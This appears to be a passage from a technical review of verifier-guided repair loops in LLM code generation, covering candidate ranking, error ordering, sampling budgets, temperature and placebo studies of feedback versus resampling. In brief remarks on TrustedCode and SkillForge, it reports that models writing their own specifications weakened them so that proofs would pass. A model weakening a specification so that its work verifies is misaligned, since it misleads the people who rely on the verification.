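In their spec2code proposal, Patil and colleagues adapted the LLM-Modulo framework from a position paper on planning by Kambhampati and others, who concluded that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves but can be useful when combined with external "critics". The main critics in spec2code are the compiler and Frama-C. Patil and colleagues call putting a critic's output into a new prompt "backprompting".

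Some evidence supports keeping the critic separate from the model. Dolcetti et al. (2026) found that models were poor at spotting faults in their own code but could often fix them when given failed tests or an analysis tool's findings. A model that misses its own mistakes does limited harm in a repair loop, because its judgment doesn't determine whether a program is finished.

The spec2code design also lets other language models and human reviewers act as critics of code quality. They can suggest improvements that no contract covers, but their approval is not a proof, so the verifier still has to check the final version.

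Patil and colleagues also want to use the feedback as training data. Pairs of verified and rejected programs would teach the model to prefer the verified ones. Unlike backprompting, which only changes the prompt for one problem, training changes the model and could improve its first attempt at the next problem. VeCoGen automates backprompting but does not train the model.

### Which candidate to repair

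The VeCoGen paper ranks candidates by unit tests, but the tool can also work without them. The project's code repository, ASSERT-KTH's *Formally Verified Code Generation using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, lists three ranking methods: random choice, test cases and proof obligations (the goals to be proved). One of its example commands ranks by proof obligations with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

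Tests and goals can rank the same programs very differently. Suppose that the contract for Exams has two postconditions, one requiring the answer 0 when k is at least 3n and the other requiring 3n − k when k is smaller. With four exams, there are 13 possible totals, from 8 to 20. If there is one unit test for each total, four possible programs score as follows:

| Program | Tests passed | Postconditions proved |
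|---|---|---|
| `*out = (k + 1) / 2;` | 1 of 13 | 0 of 2 |
| `*out = 0;` | 9 of 13 | 1 of 2 |
| `*out = 3 * n - k;` | 5 of 13 | 1 of 2 |
| The `while` loop | 13 of 13 | 0 of 2 |

The third program needs only a check for negative results, but it scores lower on the tests than a program that always returns 0. Most of the possible totals have the answer 0, so a program can score well without computing anything.

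Ranking by proof goals ties those two programs and puts the correct loop last. This may be the better ranking for a tool that can't handle loops, since it steers the model away from code the verifier won't accept. But the ranking depends on how the engineer wrote the contract. If a single postcondition had required max(0, 3n − k), the verifier would have proved it for none of the four programs, and the ranking would be random.

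Counting every goal is also misleading because RTE adds overflow goals for arithmetic, and most of these are easy to prove. A program with more arithmetic can therefore have a larger share of proved goals without being any closer to correct.

Both rankings also mean that the software always repairs the top-ranked program. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues mention an alternative by Tang and others, who use Thompson sampling to choose. For each failed program, the software estimates how likely a repair is to succeed and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. It draws a random value from each estimate and repairs the program with the highest draw. This selects promising programs most often, but occasionally selects one that the model has hardly tried to repair.

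### Which error to repair first

A longer program often fails in several ways at once, so the next prompt can either show the model all the errors or have it focus on one. The choice matters little for VeCoGen, because its functions are short and have few goals. Researchers working on Verus, a verifier for Rust, have studied it more.

*VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to turn verifier errors into the next prompt. SAFE and AlphaVerus show the model every error and let it decide what to fix. AutoVerus and VeruSAGE handle one kind of error per round, so that the prompt can include specific advice. If an expression might overflow, for example, AutoVerus asks the model for loop invariants that bound every variable in it. Both systems choose which kind to handle by following a fixed order. Mismatched types come first, because Verus attempts no proofs until the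 model has fixed them, and overflow comes before an invariant that fails at the end of a loop. StarVerus instead asks a language model to plan the order.

A fixed priority list can lead to repairing the wrong error first. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a Rust function that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. Verus reported that an invariant might fail and that the addition might overflow. VeruSAGE's list put the overflow first, and after five rounds the program still had an error and no more proved goals than at the start. When the invariant was repaired first, the program verified within five rounds. The invariant described the running total exactly, which, together with a limit on that total, also helps show that the addition can't overflow.

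No other fixed list would have worked for this program either. On the successful path, Verus reported the same two types of error three times, a failed assertion and a possible overflow. The first two times, only repairing the assertion led to a verified program, and the third time, only repairing the overflow did. At one of these points, the wrong repair led to a program with six proved goals and the right repair to one with five, so a tool that ranked the two programs by proved goals would have kept the wrong one.

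Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to choose which error to fix next from the program, the verifier's output and the earlier choices. For the training data, they let AutoVerus and VeruSAGE try fixing every reported type of error at each step and recorded where each choice led. They tested the selector on 1,270 cases by looking up the recorded results of its choices. The number of verified programs rose from 185 to 194, with 12 gained and 3 lost.

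The order of errors seems to matter much less than that one example suggests. Only 718 of the 3,224 cases in the full collection ever offered a choice of error on the path that the fixed list took. In only 39 of them, a different order led to a verified program when the fixed list did not. The 1,270 test cases included 15 of these, so even a perfect selector would have verified only 200 programs, or about 16%. Most of the failures must have other causes, such as a model that can't find the proof whichever error comes first.

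Even these few gains may be partly luck, because the researchers recorded only one repair for each choice, and a language model given the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

### How much of the history to keep

VeCoGen's prompt includes the failed program it selected most recently, but nothing from earlier rounds. If the model replaces formula A with formula B and B also fails, the next prompt contains no sign that A was wrong, so the model may try A again. Keeping every attempt in the prompt would make such repetition easier to avoid.

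Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), also used a short retry prompt. Tan trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to write verified Dafny programs and gave it up to four attempts at each task. Each retry prompt contained the original problem, the most recent failed program and the verifier's messages about it. Tan left out earlier attempts in order to test whether the model could use the latest failure alone.

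During training, a program that verified on the first attempt earned 1 point, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so success on the fourth earned about 0.42. The share of unseen tasks that the model solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1% over training.

Better repair explains only part of this. About 70% of the model's replies were in the wrong format at the start, but only 1 or 2% were by the end. That improvement alone would have let the model solve more tasks, even if it had learned nothing about using the verifier's messages. Tan also did not train a version with the full history, so the result shows that a short prompt can work but not that it is better than the full history.

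*TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) took the opposite approach. Its system uses Claude Sonnet 4 to translate Python functions into WhyML, the language of the Why3 verification platform, and to write their specifications. After a failure, the prompt includes the earlier code and errors, with an instruction to analyse all of them before trying again. With up to ten tries, the system verified nine of ten functions, failing only on bubble sort.

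The full history did not stop the model from repeating a mistake. While translating a greatest common divisor function, the model used the wrong syntax for the remainder operation, switched to an unsuitable division module and then made the same mistake again before it found a solution. Danial and Khan partly blame Why3's error messages, which gave the model too little context. Repeating a message in the prompt is unlikely to help if the message doesn't make the cause of the error clear.

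The success rate is also hard to compare with VeCoGen's or Tan's because the model wrote the specifications too. It could make the proof easier by writing weaker specifications, and Danial and Khan found that it used simpler ones when complex ones were too difficult.

A full history also makes the prompts longer. Over ten repair rounds, a tool that shows the model only the latest attempt sends ten failed programs in total, while one that keeps the full history sends 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. The extra length is trivial for functions of about ten lines, but for a 180-line module, about the length of Claude's attempts at Scania's steering fluid warning, the tenth repair prompt would contain 1,800 lines of rejected code.

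## How do repair rounds, candidates per call and temperature change the solve rate?

The number of candidates per call and the maximum number of repair rounds control how many programs VeCoGen tries, and the temperature controls how much those programs vary. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues ran the tool on their 15 problems in six configurations, of which A is the default.

| | Candidates per call | Temperature | Repair rounds | Prompt | Model | Solved | Total time |
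|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | One-shot | GPT-3.5-turbo | 13 of 15 | 3,722 s |
| B | 1 | 0 | 10 | One-shot | GPT-3.5-turbo | 7 of 15 | 2,062 s |
| C | 100 | 1 | 0 | One-shot | GPT-3.5-turbo | 12 of 15 | 5,479 s |
| D | 10 | 1 | 10 | Zero-shot | GPT-3.5-turbo | 13 of 15 | 5,404 s |
| E | 10 | 1 | 10 | One-shot | GPT-4o | 14 of 15 | 830 s |
| F | 10 | 1 | 10 | One-shot | Llama-3.1-70B | 15 of 15 | 3,782 s |

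All three models came out in 2024 or earlier, and today's models are far stronger. The group may be preparing newer results, since the instructions in ASSERT-KTH's code repository include a command that runs GPT-5-nano on a folder called `journal_problems`. However, the instructions include no results, and Sevenhuijsen's KTH profile page, *Merlijn Arno Lothar Sevenhuijsen*, lists three conference papers from 2025 as recent work and no journal article. The evidence on VeCoGen's settings is therefore limited to these six runs.

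### The limits of 15 problems

Configuration A solved 87% of its 15 problems, which is a small sample. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the true solve rates reasonably consistent with a result, runs from about 62% to 96%. The interval for B, which solved seven problems, runs from about 25% to 70%, so the two overlap.

Both configurations attempted the same problems, so a paired comparison, like the earlier one between prompts with and without English, is more informative. If A's thirteen solved problems include all seven that B solved, the configurations differ on six problems, all solved only by A. If the configurations were equally good, the probability that all six would favour the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 0.03.

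This is moderate evidence of a real difference, but its strength depends on which problems B solved, and the paper lists individual problems only for A. If B solved one of the two problems that A missed, the split would be 7 to 1 and the probability would rise to 0.07. The value of 0.03 is also weaker evidence because it is the most extreme of five comparisons with A.

A and C differ by one problem, which is too little to support Sevenhuijsen and colleagues' conclusion that repairing candidates works better than generating more of them at the start. They appear to have run each configuration once, and at temperature 1 the model writes different programs every time. If A always solved 11 of the problems and had an even chance of solving each of the other four, it would solve 13 on average, but the totals from two runs would differ 73% of the time, and by at least two problems 29% of the time.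 Chance could therefore easily account for the differences among A, C, D, E and F.

### Repair rounds

In configuration A, the model solved nine problems in its first call. It solved three more in the first repair round, one more in the third and none in the last seven, for a total of 13.

Those seven rounds took a long time because the tool generated ten more candidates per round for each of the two unsolved problems, and a solver that can't find a proof may run until its time limit. The two problems took 2,346 of the 3,722 seconds. If all rounds took about equally long, limiting the tool to three would have saved about 1,490 seconds, or 40% of the total, and it would still have solved 13 problems. But nobody could have known that in advance, and on another set of problems the tool might solve one in the fifth round.

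A larger experiment in *SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar curve. The system turns English descriptions into verified Dafny programs, using GPT-5.5 at temperature 0 and writing one program at a time. When verification fails, it sorts the error into one of four categories and uses a repair prompt designed for that category. It makes up to four repairs.

| Repairs so far | VeCoGen, configuration A | SkillForge |
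|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 15 (60%) | 127 of 178 (71%) |
| 1 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 148 of 178 (83%) |
| 2 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 158 of 178 (89%) |
| 3 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 161 of 178 (90%) |
| 4 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 163 of 178 (92%) |
| 10 | 13 of 15 (87%) | Not tested |

The VeCoGen and SkillForge curves can be compared only in shape, because one VeCoGen round produces ten candidates while one SkillForge repair produces a single program. SkillForge also writes its own specifications and can change them during repair, so a program can verify without doing what the task asked. Of the 163 verified programs, 154 were equivalent to a reference solution.

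SkillForge's first repair solved 21 of the 51 remaining tasks (41%), and the next three solved 10 of 30 (33%), 3 of 20 (15%) and 2 of 17 (12%). The rate may have fallen because later repairs were less effective, or because the tasks left after each repair were harder on average. For example, suppose that half of 100 tasks have a 50% chance of success on every attempt and the other half are impossible. The first attempt solves about 25 of the 100 tasks (25%), the second about 12 of the remaining 75 (17%) and the third about 6 of the remaining 63 (10%), even though each task's chance of success stays the same. The solve rates alone don't show which explanation is right, but in both cases a fifth repair would probably gain little.

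Some of SkillForge's figures are inconsistent. SkillForge reports an average of 1.8 attempts per verified program, but the counts in the table give 1.36. It also tests a simpler loop that shows GPT-5.5 the error and asks for a fix, much as VeCoGen does. This loop verified 58% of the tasks at the first attempt and 74% after up to five repairs. A separate run with only one attempt per task verified 62%, even though the two runs should have started the same way. Either the prompts differed or two runs at temperature 0 can differ by seven tasks out of 178.

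Neither experiment varies the number of repairs and the number of candidates independently. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, did this for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks each step of a proof. In their system, one model proposes several candidates for the next step. When Lean rejects a candidate, a second model receives the error message and tries to correct that step. The researchers tested all 16 combinations of four candidate budgets and four repair limits on the same 1,990 theorems. Twelve of the results are:

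| Candidates per step | No repair | Up to 1 repair | Up to 3 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 20.9% | 23.8% | 24.3% |
| 5 | 29.9% | 33.5% | 34.0% |
| 8 | 34.8% | 38.7% | 38.8% |

In each row, the first repair accounts for 84% to 96% of the gain from three repairs. With one candidate per step, allowing one repair gained 38 theorems and lost none. The paired test that gave p = 0.03 for VeCoGen's possible 6–0 split gives p ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹² for this one, so the gain is very unlikely to be luck.

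Extra candidates raised the solve rate much more than extra repairs did. Going from one candidate to eight added 27.7 percentage points without any repair, while allowing three repairs never added more than 4.1 points. The extra candidates also made the search almost seven times slower. These percentages don't carry over to VeCoGen, because each candidate was for a single proof step, and a C function has to be right as a whole.

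One round of repair can be enough, but isn't always. *ConVer* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to help verify existing C programs, and more than 93% of the programs it verified on its main benchmark needed only one round of refinement. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with their proofs. As the system made more model calls, the share of programs passing tests rose quickly towards 100%, while the share with complete proofs rose much more slowly. A limit of three rounds may be enough for short functions without loops but too low when the proof is the hard part.

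For newly written C code, the most recent results don't isolate the effect of repair. Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, built VeriGen-C, which writes both the C code and its ACSL contract from an English requirement and checks them with Frama-C. They compared it with a single unrepaired attempt on three benchmarks, counting a program only if its contract also kept the substance of the requirement:

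| Benchmark | Single attempt | VeriGen-C |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 5.5% | 44.5% |
| FM-Bench | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 6.5% | 58.7% |

These gains are large, but VeriGen-C also gives the model detailed rules for writing code that Frama-C can prove, such as using simple loops and named counters. Some of the improvement must come from better first attempts, but the totals don't show how much.

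### Candidates per call

Suppose that each candidate for a problem has the same probability p of passing verification, independently of the others. The probability that k candidates all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.02, ten candidates have an 18% chance of including a verified program and 100 candidates have an 87% chance. The benefit of the extra 90 depends heavily on p:

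| Chance per candidate | With 10 candidates | With 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) gives a general account of which problems benefit most from another candidate. It measures a problem's hardness as −1/ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single candidate succeeds. This is close to 1/p when p is small. With a budget of k candidates, one more helps most on problems whose hardness equals k. The benefit drops to about a third of its maximum for problems roughly six times harder or three times easier. It drops because much easier problems will almost certainly be solved without the extra candidate, and much harder ones will probably remain unsolved even with it.

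VeCoGen's first call in configuration A and its only call in configuration C used the same prompt, model and temperature, and differed only in the number of candidates. Ten candidates solved nine problems, and 100 solved 12. Apparently, most of the problems were either easy enough to solve with ten candidates or too hard to solve with 100.

For each problem, the tool generates at most 110 programs in configuration A, 11 in B and 100 in C. If each program were an independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, the formula would give a rough chance of solving the problem of 89% in A, 20% in B and 87% in C. The number of programs alone could therefore explain why the actual solve rates are close in A and C and much lower in B, even if feedback and temperature had no effect.

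Configuration A generated far fewer programs than configuration C, although its maximum budget per problem was slightly larger (110 programs versus 100). A stops after a call that produces a verified program, so it generated 10 programs for each of nine problems, 20 for each of three, 40 for one and 110 for each of the two it never solved, or 410 in total. C requested 100 for every problem, or 1,500 in total, which may be why it took longer. Requesting candidates in small batches saves work on easy problems even if the feedback between batches is useless.

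The formula can mislead because the 110 programs in configuration A are not 110 independent attempts. At temperature 0 the candidates are nearly identical, so ten are little more likely to include a solution than one. In a repair round, all ten candidates come from a prompt with the same failed program, which can change p. If that program is nearly right and raises p to 0.1, the round has a 65% chance of success. If it leads the model to a wrong approach and lowers p to 0.005, the chance is 5%.

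Another mistake is to put an average into the formula. In the 2025 experiment on Scania's truck software, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues verified 59 of 800 programs for one module, using forty combinations of model and prompting technique. With p = 59/800, or about 0.074, the formula gives ten candidates a 54% chance of success, but this assumes that every combination works equally often. If three combinations produced all the successes, by working almost every time, ten candidates from a combination picked at random would have about a 7.5% chance. Averages over problems of different difficulty exaggerate the benefit of extra candidates in the same way.

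Finally, a model can make the same mistake every time. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) reports ten separate first attempts at a program called SRanger. All ten compiled but failed in two verifiers, Dafny and Isabelle, because each contained the same clash with the reserved word `clock`. The attempts were independent, but they shared a model and a prompt that made this error very likely. Each attempt's chance of success was therefore probably close to zero, and ten more would probably have failed too.

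To use the formula, researchers need an estimate of p for each problem. The usual method comes from a 2021 paper by Chen and others on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They popularised pass@k, the probability that at least one of k candidates is correct. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, give the estimator. If c of N candidates are correct, then

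pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k candidates that contain no correct one. If one of 20 candidates is correct, for example, half of all groups of ten include it, so pass@10 is 50%. Using p = 1/20 in the simpler formula gives only 40%, and on average that method comes out too low.

Configuration C used 100 candidates per call, partly following the Codex paper's example. If the researchers verified every candidate and counted the successes for each problem, they could use that paper's pass@k estimator to estimate how many problems 10, 20 or 50 candidates would solve, without calling the model again. The counts would also show which of the 12 solved problems depended on a single successful candidate.

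### Temperature

Configuration B solved six fewer problems than A. It used a temperature of 0 instead of 1 and generated one candidate per call instead of ten, so it tried at most a tenth as many programs. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues take the difference as evidence for a higher temperature, but the smaller number of candidates could also have caused it.

A's first call is a fairer comparison with B because it produced ten programs per problem, and B produced at most 11. It solved nine problems and B solved seven, which shrinks the gap from six problems to two, even though B had feedback. Most of the original gap may therefore be unrelated to temperature.

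Two missing runs would help to separate the settings:

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate per call | 7 of 15 (B) | Not run |
| 10 candidates per call | Not run | 13 of 15 (A) |

The run with one candidate at temperature 1 would be the more useful. If it also solved about seven problems, the number of candidates would explain the gap. If it solved about 13, temperature would explain it. Ten candidates at temperature 0 would probably do about as well as B. Runs with ten candidates at temperatures 0.3 and 0.7 would show whether the default of 1 is too high. Each combination would need several repeats because single runs vary so much.

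Temperature 0 can also make a repair loop repeat the same program until the rounds run out. If the model returns a program unchanged, the verifier normally gives the same feedback, so the next prompt is identical and the model returns the same program again. SkillForge checks for this and generates a new program at temperature 0.3 when a repair changes nothing. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues describe no such check in VeCoGen, so some of B's ten rounds may have been repetitions.

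Orly and colleagues studied temperature much more thoroughly. They tested four models with up to about 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and reasoning about what other people believe. They tried 16 to 38 temperatures, ranging from 0.075 to 4.2, and typically collected 1,500 answers per question from each model at each temperature. This let them measure how the chance of a correct answer changes with temperature for each question.

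Almost all the questions followed one of two patterns. At temperature 0 a model always gives the same answer, so its chance of success is either 1 or 0. If that answer is correct, raising the temperature can only introduce mistakes, and the chance of success falls steadily. If it is wrong, some randomness can produce a correct answer, so the chance of success rises to a single peak and then falls as the output turns into nonsense. For many of the easier questions in the second group, the peak came at a temperature only slightly above 0.

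The best temperature therefore depends on the number of candidates. Take two made-up problems. At a low temperature the model solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 0.1% of the time. At a higher temperature it solves them 60% and 3% of the time. The average chance of solving a problem is then:

| Candidates | Low temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 32% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% |
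| 100 | 55% | 98% |

With one candidate, the higher temperature does worse overall because it lowers the chance of solving the easy problem by more than it raises the chance of solving the hard one. With 100 candidates, the easy problem is almost certain to be solved at either temperature, so the difference in solve rate depends only on the hard problem.

Chen and others reported in 2021 that Codex needed higher temperatures for larger numbers of samples. This need not happen with every set of problems, and *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for it. VeCoGen may therefore have no single best temperature. A low one might suit the single candidate in B, while a higher one might suit the ten candidates in A or the 100 in C.

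Different problems have different best temperatures, so a tool could also spread its candidates over several. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 samples at each of several temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and pooled them. Orly and colleagues calculated the best mixture of temperatures for each budget. At some budgets, this mixture beat any single temperature used for all budgets by about 10%, but a single temperature chosen for each budget did almost as well. An even spread did slightly worse than a well-chosen single temperature, but it could still be a sensible default for someone who can't run a tuning experiment first.

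Other studies of code generation favour moderate temperatures. *S* (2025), a paper on using extra computation to improve generated code, found that temperatures from 0.2 to 0.7 increased the share of problems solved by at least one of several samples, while 0.95 did not increase it further. For verified Dafny programs, *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that temperatures from 0 to 0.4 generally worked best for first attempts, because the models kept more closely to Dafny's strict syntax. Slightly higher temperatures sometimes helped during repair, when a different algorithm was needed. These Dafny results are preliminary, as they come from a subset of 60 problems with at most five attempts each. The study then used whichever temperature had worked best for each model and prompt, which can make the final results look better than they would on new problems.

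This suggests that VeCoGen's temperature of 1 may be higher than necessary for ten candidates. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same temperature can produce much more variety in one model than in another. Orly and colleagues also graded code with unit tests, which a correct function can pass even if its structure would prevent a solver from verifying it. If high temperatures lead to more unusual code, they could do more harm when every candidate needs a proof.

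### A stronger model

Configurations E and F differ from A only in the model. GPT-4o solved 14 problems and Llama-3.1-70B solved all 15, including the Exams problem, which GPT-3.5-turbo failed to solve. Even the difference between A's 13 and Llama's 15 is weak evidence that Llama is better. Only one of the two models solved each of the remaining two problems, and if the models were equally good, the same model would solve both with probability 0.5.

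Run time is a poor measure of a model's ability because it combines the model's speed, the number of rounds and the time solvers spend on failed proofs. GPT-4o's run was more than four times as fast as A's, while Llama solved every problem but took slightly longer than A. GPT-4o left one problem unsolved and presumably used all ten repair rounds on it, yet its entire run took less time than A spent on either of its two failures.

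The sampling formula shows why a better model could matter more than any other setting. If a new model raises the chance per candidate from 2% to 20%, ten independent candidates have an 89% chance of including a verified program. The old model would need 110 candidates to reach the same chance. The other settings make a difference only on harder problems, because extra rounds and candidates add almost nothing on problems this easy.

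*ConVer* compares three newer models on existing C programs. On 45 programs from a Frama-C benchmark, GPT-OSS 120b succeeded on 43 (96%), Qwen-Plus on 40 (89%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 37 (82%). On a harder set, the rates fell to between 46% and 62%, and the more capable models did better.

Unlike VeCoGen's three models, newer models also have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. *AxDafny* (2026) tested a similar verifier-guided loop with four combinations of frontier model and reasoning setting on 100 easy programming tasks in Dafny, and the share of verified programs varied with both. More reasoning uses more computation per call, so a comparison of current models has to count that computation along with the number of candidates and repair rounds.

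## Does verifier feedback help more than simply trying again?

A repair round gives the model another attempt and shows it a failed program with the verifier's message about that program. Another attempt can raise the solve rate even if the program and message are useless, so VeCoGen's rise from 9 to 13 solved problems during repair doesn't show that either of them helped.

### A fair comparison

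The simplest alternative to repair is resampling, which sends the original prompt again without mentioning the failure. A fair test gives both methods the same model and the same budget. It also includes a placebo group, in which the model sees its failed program and is told only that the program failed. This separates the effect of the verifier's message from the effect of seeing the failed program.

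| Method | Another attempt | Failed program | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Yes | No | None |
| Placebo | Yes | Yes | Only that the program failed |
| Repair | Yes | Yes | The real error report |

The difference between placebo and resampling measures the effect of showing the failed program, and the difference between repair and placebo measures the effect of the error report. The sum of the two effects is what matters when choosing a method, and it can be negative even if the error report helps.

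Researchers can compare repair with fresh attempts using an equal number of programs or an equal number of tokens. Repair prompts are longer, so repair gets more computation when the number of programs is equal. Counting programs is still sensible for C code, because the solvers have to check every program.

### VeCoGen's own runs

Sevenhuijsen and colleagues solved 13 problems with repair and 12 with 100 fresh candidates, which is too close to favour either method.

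The repair run solved 12 problems within 20 programs per problem, while resampling took up to 100 to reach the same total. This fivefold difference may overstate the saving, because resampling could have solved all 12 within its first 20 programs. A pass@k estimate for 20 fresh programs would help settle this. A result near 12 would suggest that the first repair round added nothing, while one near nine or ten would suggest that it helped.

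In the runs without the contract in the prompt, the model was told only that its program did not verify, so these runs come close to testing simple retries. Repair solved three of the five remaining problems in these runs, compared with four of six in the runs with detailed feedback. But the prompts in the detailed-feedback runs also contained the contract, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

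### Self-repair at equal cost

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) had earlier raised doubts about repair. In that study, models wrote several Python programs, explained what was wrong with each one that failed its unit tests, and wrote a corrected version. The researchers compared the pass rate with that of the same number of fresh programs, counting both first attempts and repairs in the total.

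They found that the way the budget is divided matters. With GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of programming challenges, two ways of spending about 20 programs gave these results:

| First programs | Repairs of each | Total programs | Pass rate relative to resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 0.97 |

Repair did slightly better than resampling when the model started from ten programs and slightly worse when it started from two. Olausson and colleagues explain that more starting programs make it more likely that at least one is close to correct. Each VeCoGen repair round resembles the two-program setup, because all ten new programs are generated from the same earlier program.

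In the best configuration, repair with GPT-4 beat resampling by 8% on APPS. GPT-3.5 gained little from repair overall, but up to 34% on the hardest tasks. Predicting when repair would help more than resampling was difficult, because programs for easy tasks are easier to fix but also easier to write correctly from scratch.

Better explanations helped much more. When a stronger model explained a weaker model's errors, repair beat resampling at every budget tested. In a small test with human programmers, replacing GPT-4's own explanations with the programmers' raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. Unlike an unproved goal from WP, these explanations described the mistake.

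### Placebo messages for code

In 2026, two researchers added the missing placebo groups. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open-weight model, on 378 short Python tasks. Each model made one attempt at every task and then up to eight retries at temperature 0.8. The retries used one of four prompts:

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
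|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test results and written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, repair with test results did 12.2 percentage points better than a single attempt but 6.1 points worse than resampling. Without the resampling group, a researcher would have concluded that the feedback helped more than simply trying again.

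The test results included the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. WP can't reliably supply concrete counterexamples like these, yet the test results produced no statistically detectable gain over the placebo at any model size.

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, the tendency of a model to make small edits to a program in its prompt when it should try a different approach. When the prompt contained the failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, since adding two solved programs from other tasks made no significant difference. Asking for a written diagnosis first reduced the copying, but it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as resampling and never did significantly better.

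Verma recommends stopping after about two retries. This seems too early for anyone who can run more, because the first two retries produced only about half of the gain from eight.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied harder cases. İşcan took three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and selected 290 combinations of model and task in which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each prompt then produced four new programs per case:

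| Added to the original task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| An instruction to correct the failed solution | 23 |
| Failed tests | 15 |
| Failed program | 8 |
| Failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program and failed tests | 26 |

The program-based prompts also contained the instruction to correct the solution. In these prompts, the failed tests did help. Shown alongside the failed program, they more than doubled the number of solved cases compared with a placebo of the same layout (p = 0.004). But this only made up for the harm done by showing the failed program, so full repair solved about as many cases as resampling. In a further sample of 60 cases, the placebo did slightly better than the failed tests, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

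Full repair and resampling each solved 26 cases, but only six were the same, so together they solved 46. Two separate batches of fresh programs would also solve partly different cases by chance, so this result alone doesn't justify combining the two methods.

In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) next tried to teach small models using patterns in their earlier errors. On 40 difficult cases, the models solved 10 with the patterns in their prompts and 12 with a placebo. They solved 8 with a small add-on trained on error information, the same as with no training, and 10 with an add-on trained on mismatched errors. These results show no sign that error content helps, but the samples are too small to rule out a benefit.

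### Failed proofs and error messages in Lean

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, studied each part of a repair prompt separately, using Lean proofs instead of programs and unit tests. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, with its reasoning mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write proofs. The problems came from MiniF2F, a collection of math competition problems, and were ones the models rarely solved.

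For each problem, the researchers selected one failed proof and its error message, then had the model make four new attempts with each prompt. Some prompts instead contained an error message from a different problem, chosen to be similar in type and length. Such a message is a stronger placebo than generic advice because it looks like real feedback.

| Added to the original problem | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek, of 137 |
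|---|---|---|
| Request for a correct, complete proof (resampling) | 45 | 34 |
| The request and a notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| The above and the correct error message | 41 | 30 |
| The above and a similar but wrong error message | 47 | 32 |
| The notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The above and the correct error message | 40 | 12 |
| The above and a similar but wrong error message | 27 | 12 |
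| The notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

The totals include 30 problems written in a notation that the current Lean library rejects, so no attempt at them could succeed. Leaving them out does not change the conclusions.

Showing a model its own failed proof cut the number of problems it solved by roughly half or more. A failed proof of another theorem did not cause a similar drop, so the harm comes from something specific to the model's own attempt. Copying is a plausible cause, though it may not explain all of the loss. DeepSeek reproduced its failed proof exactly in 60.8% of attempts when that proof was in the prompt, but in only 1.6% when the prompt contained a different theorem's proof. For Qwen, the shares were 16.6% and 0.6%.

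The correct error message raised Qwen's total from 18 to 40 when it appeared next to the failed proof, compared with 27 for the similar but wrong message. Without the failed proof, the correct message did no better than the wrong one. DeepSeek gained nothing from the correct message, with or without the failed proof.

Most of Qwen's gain came from problems where the failed proof used obsolete Lean 3 syntax, which Lean 4 rejects. The correct message raised the number of solved problems from eight to 25 among these 50, but only from ten to 15 among the other 117. The model can use a message about an unknown name to identify that the proof is in the wrong version of Lean, then fix every line with the same problem.

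Li and Li also ran longer repair loops of up to 64 attempts. They ran each model ten times on each problem in its own set of 11, and the prompts included as much of the recent history as would fit.

| Success within 64 attempts | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Earlier error messages only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Earlier failed proofs only | 22.7% | 24.5% |
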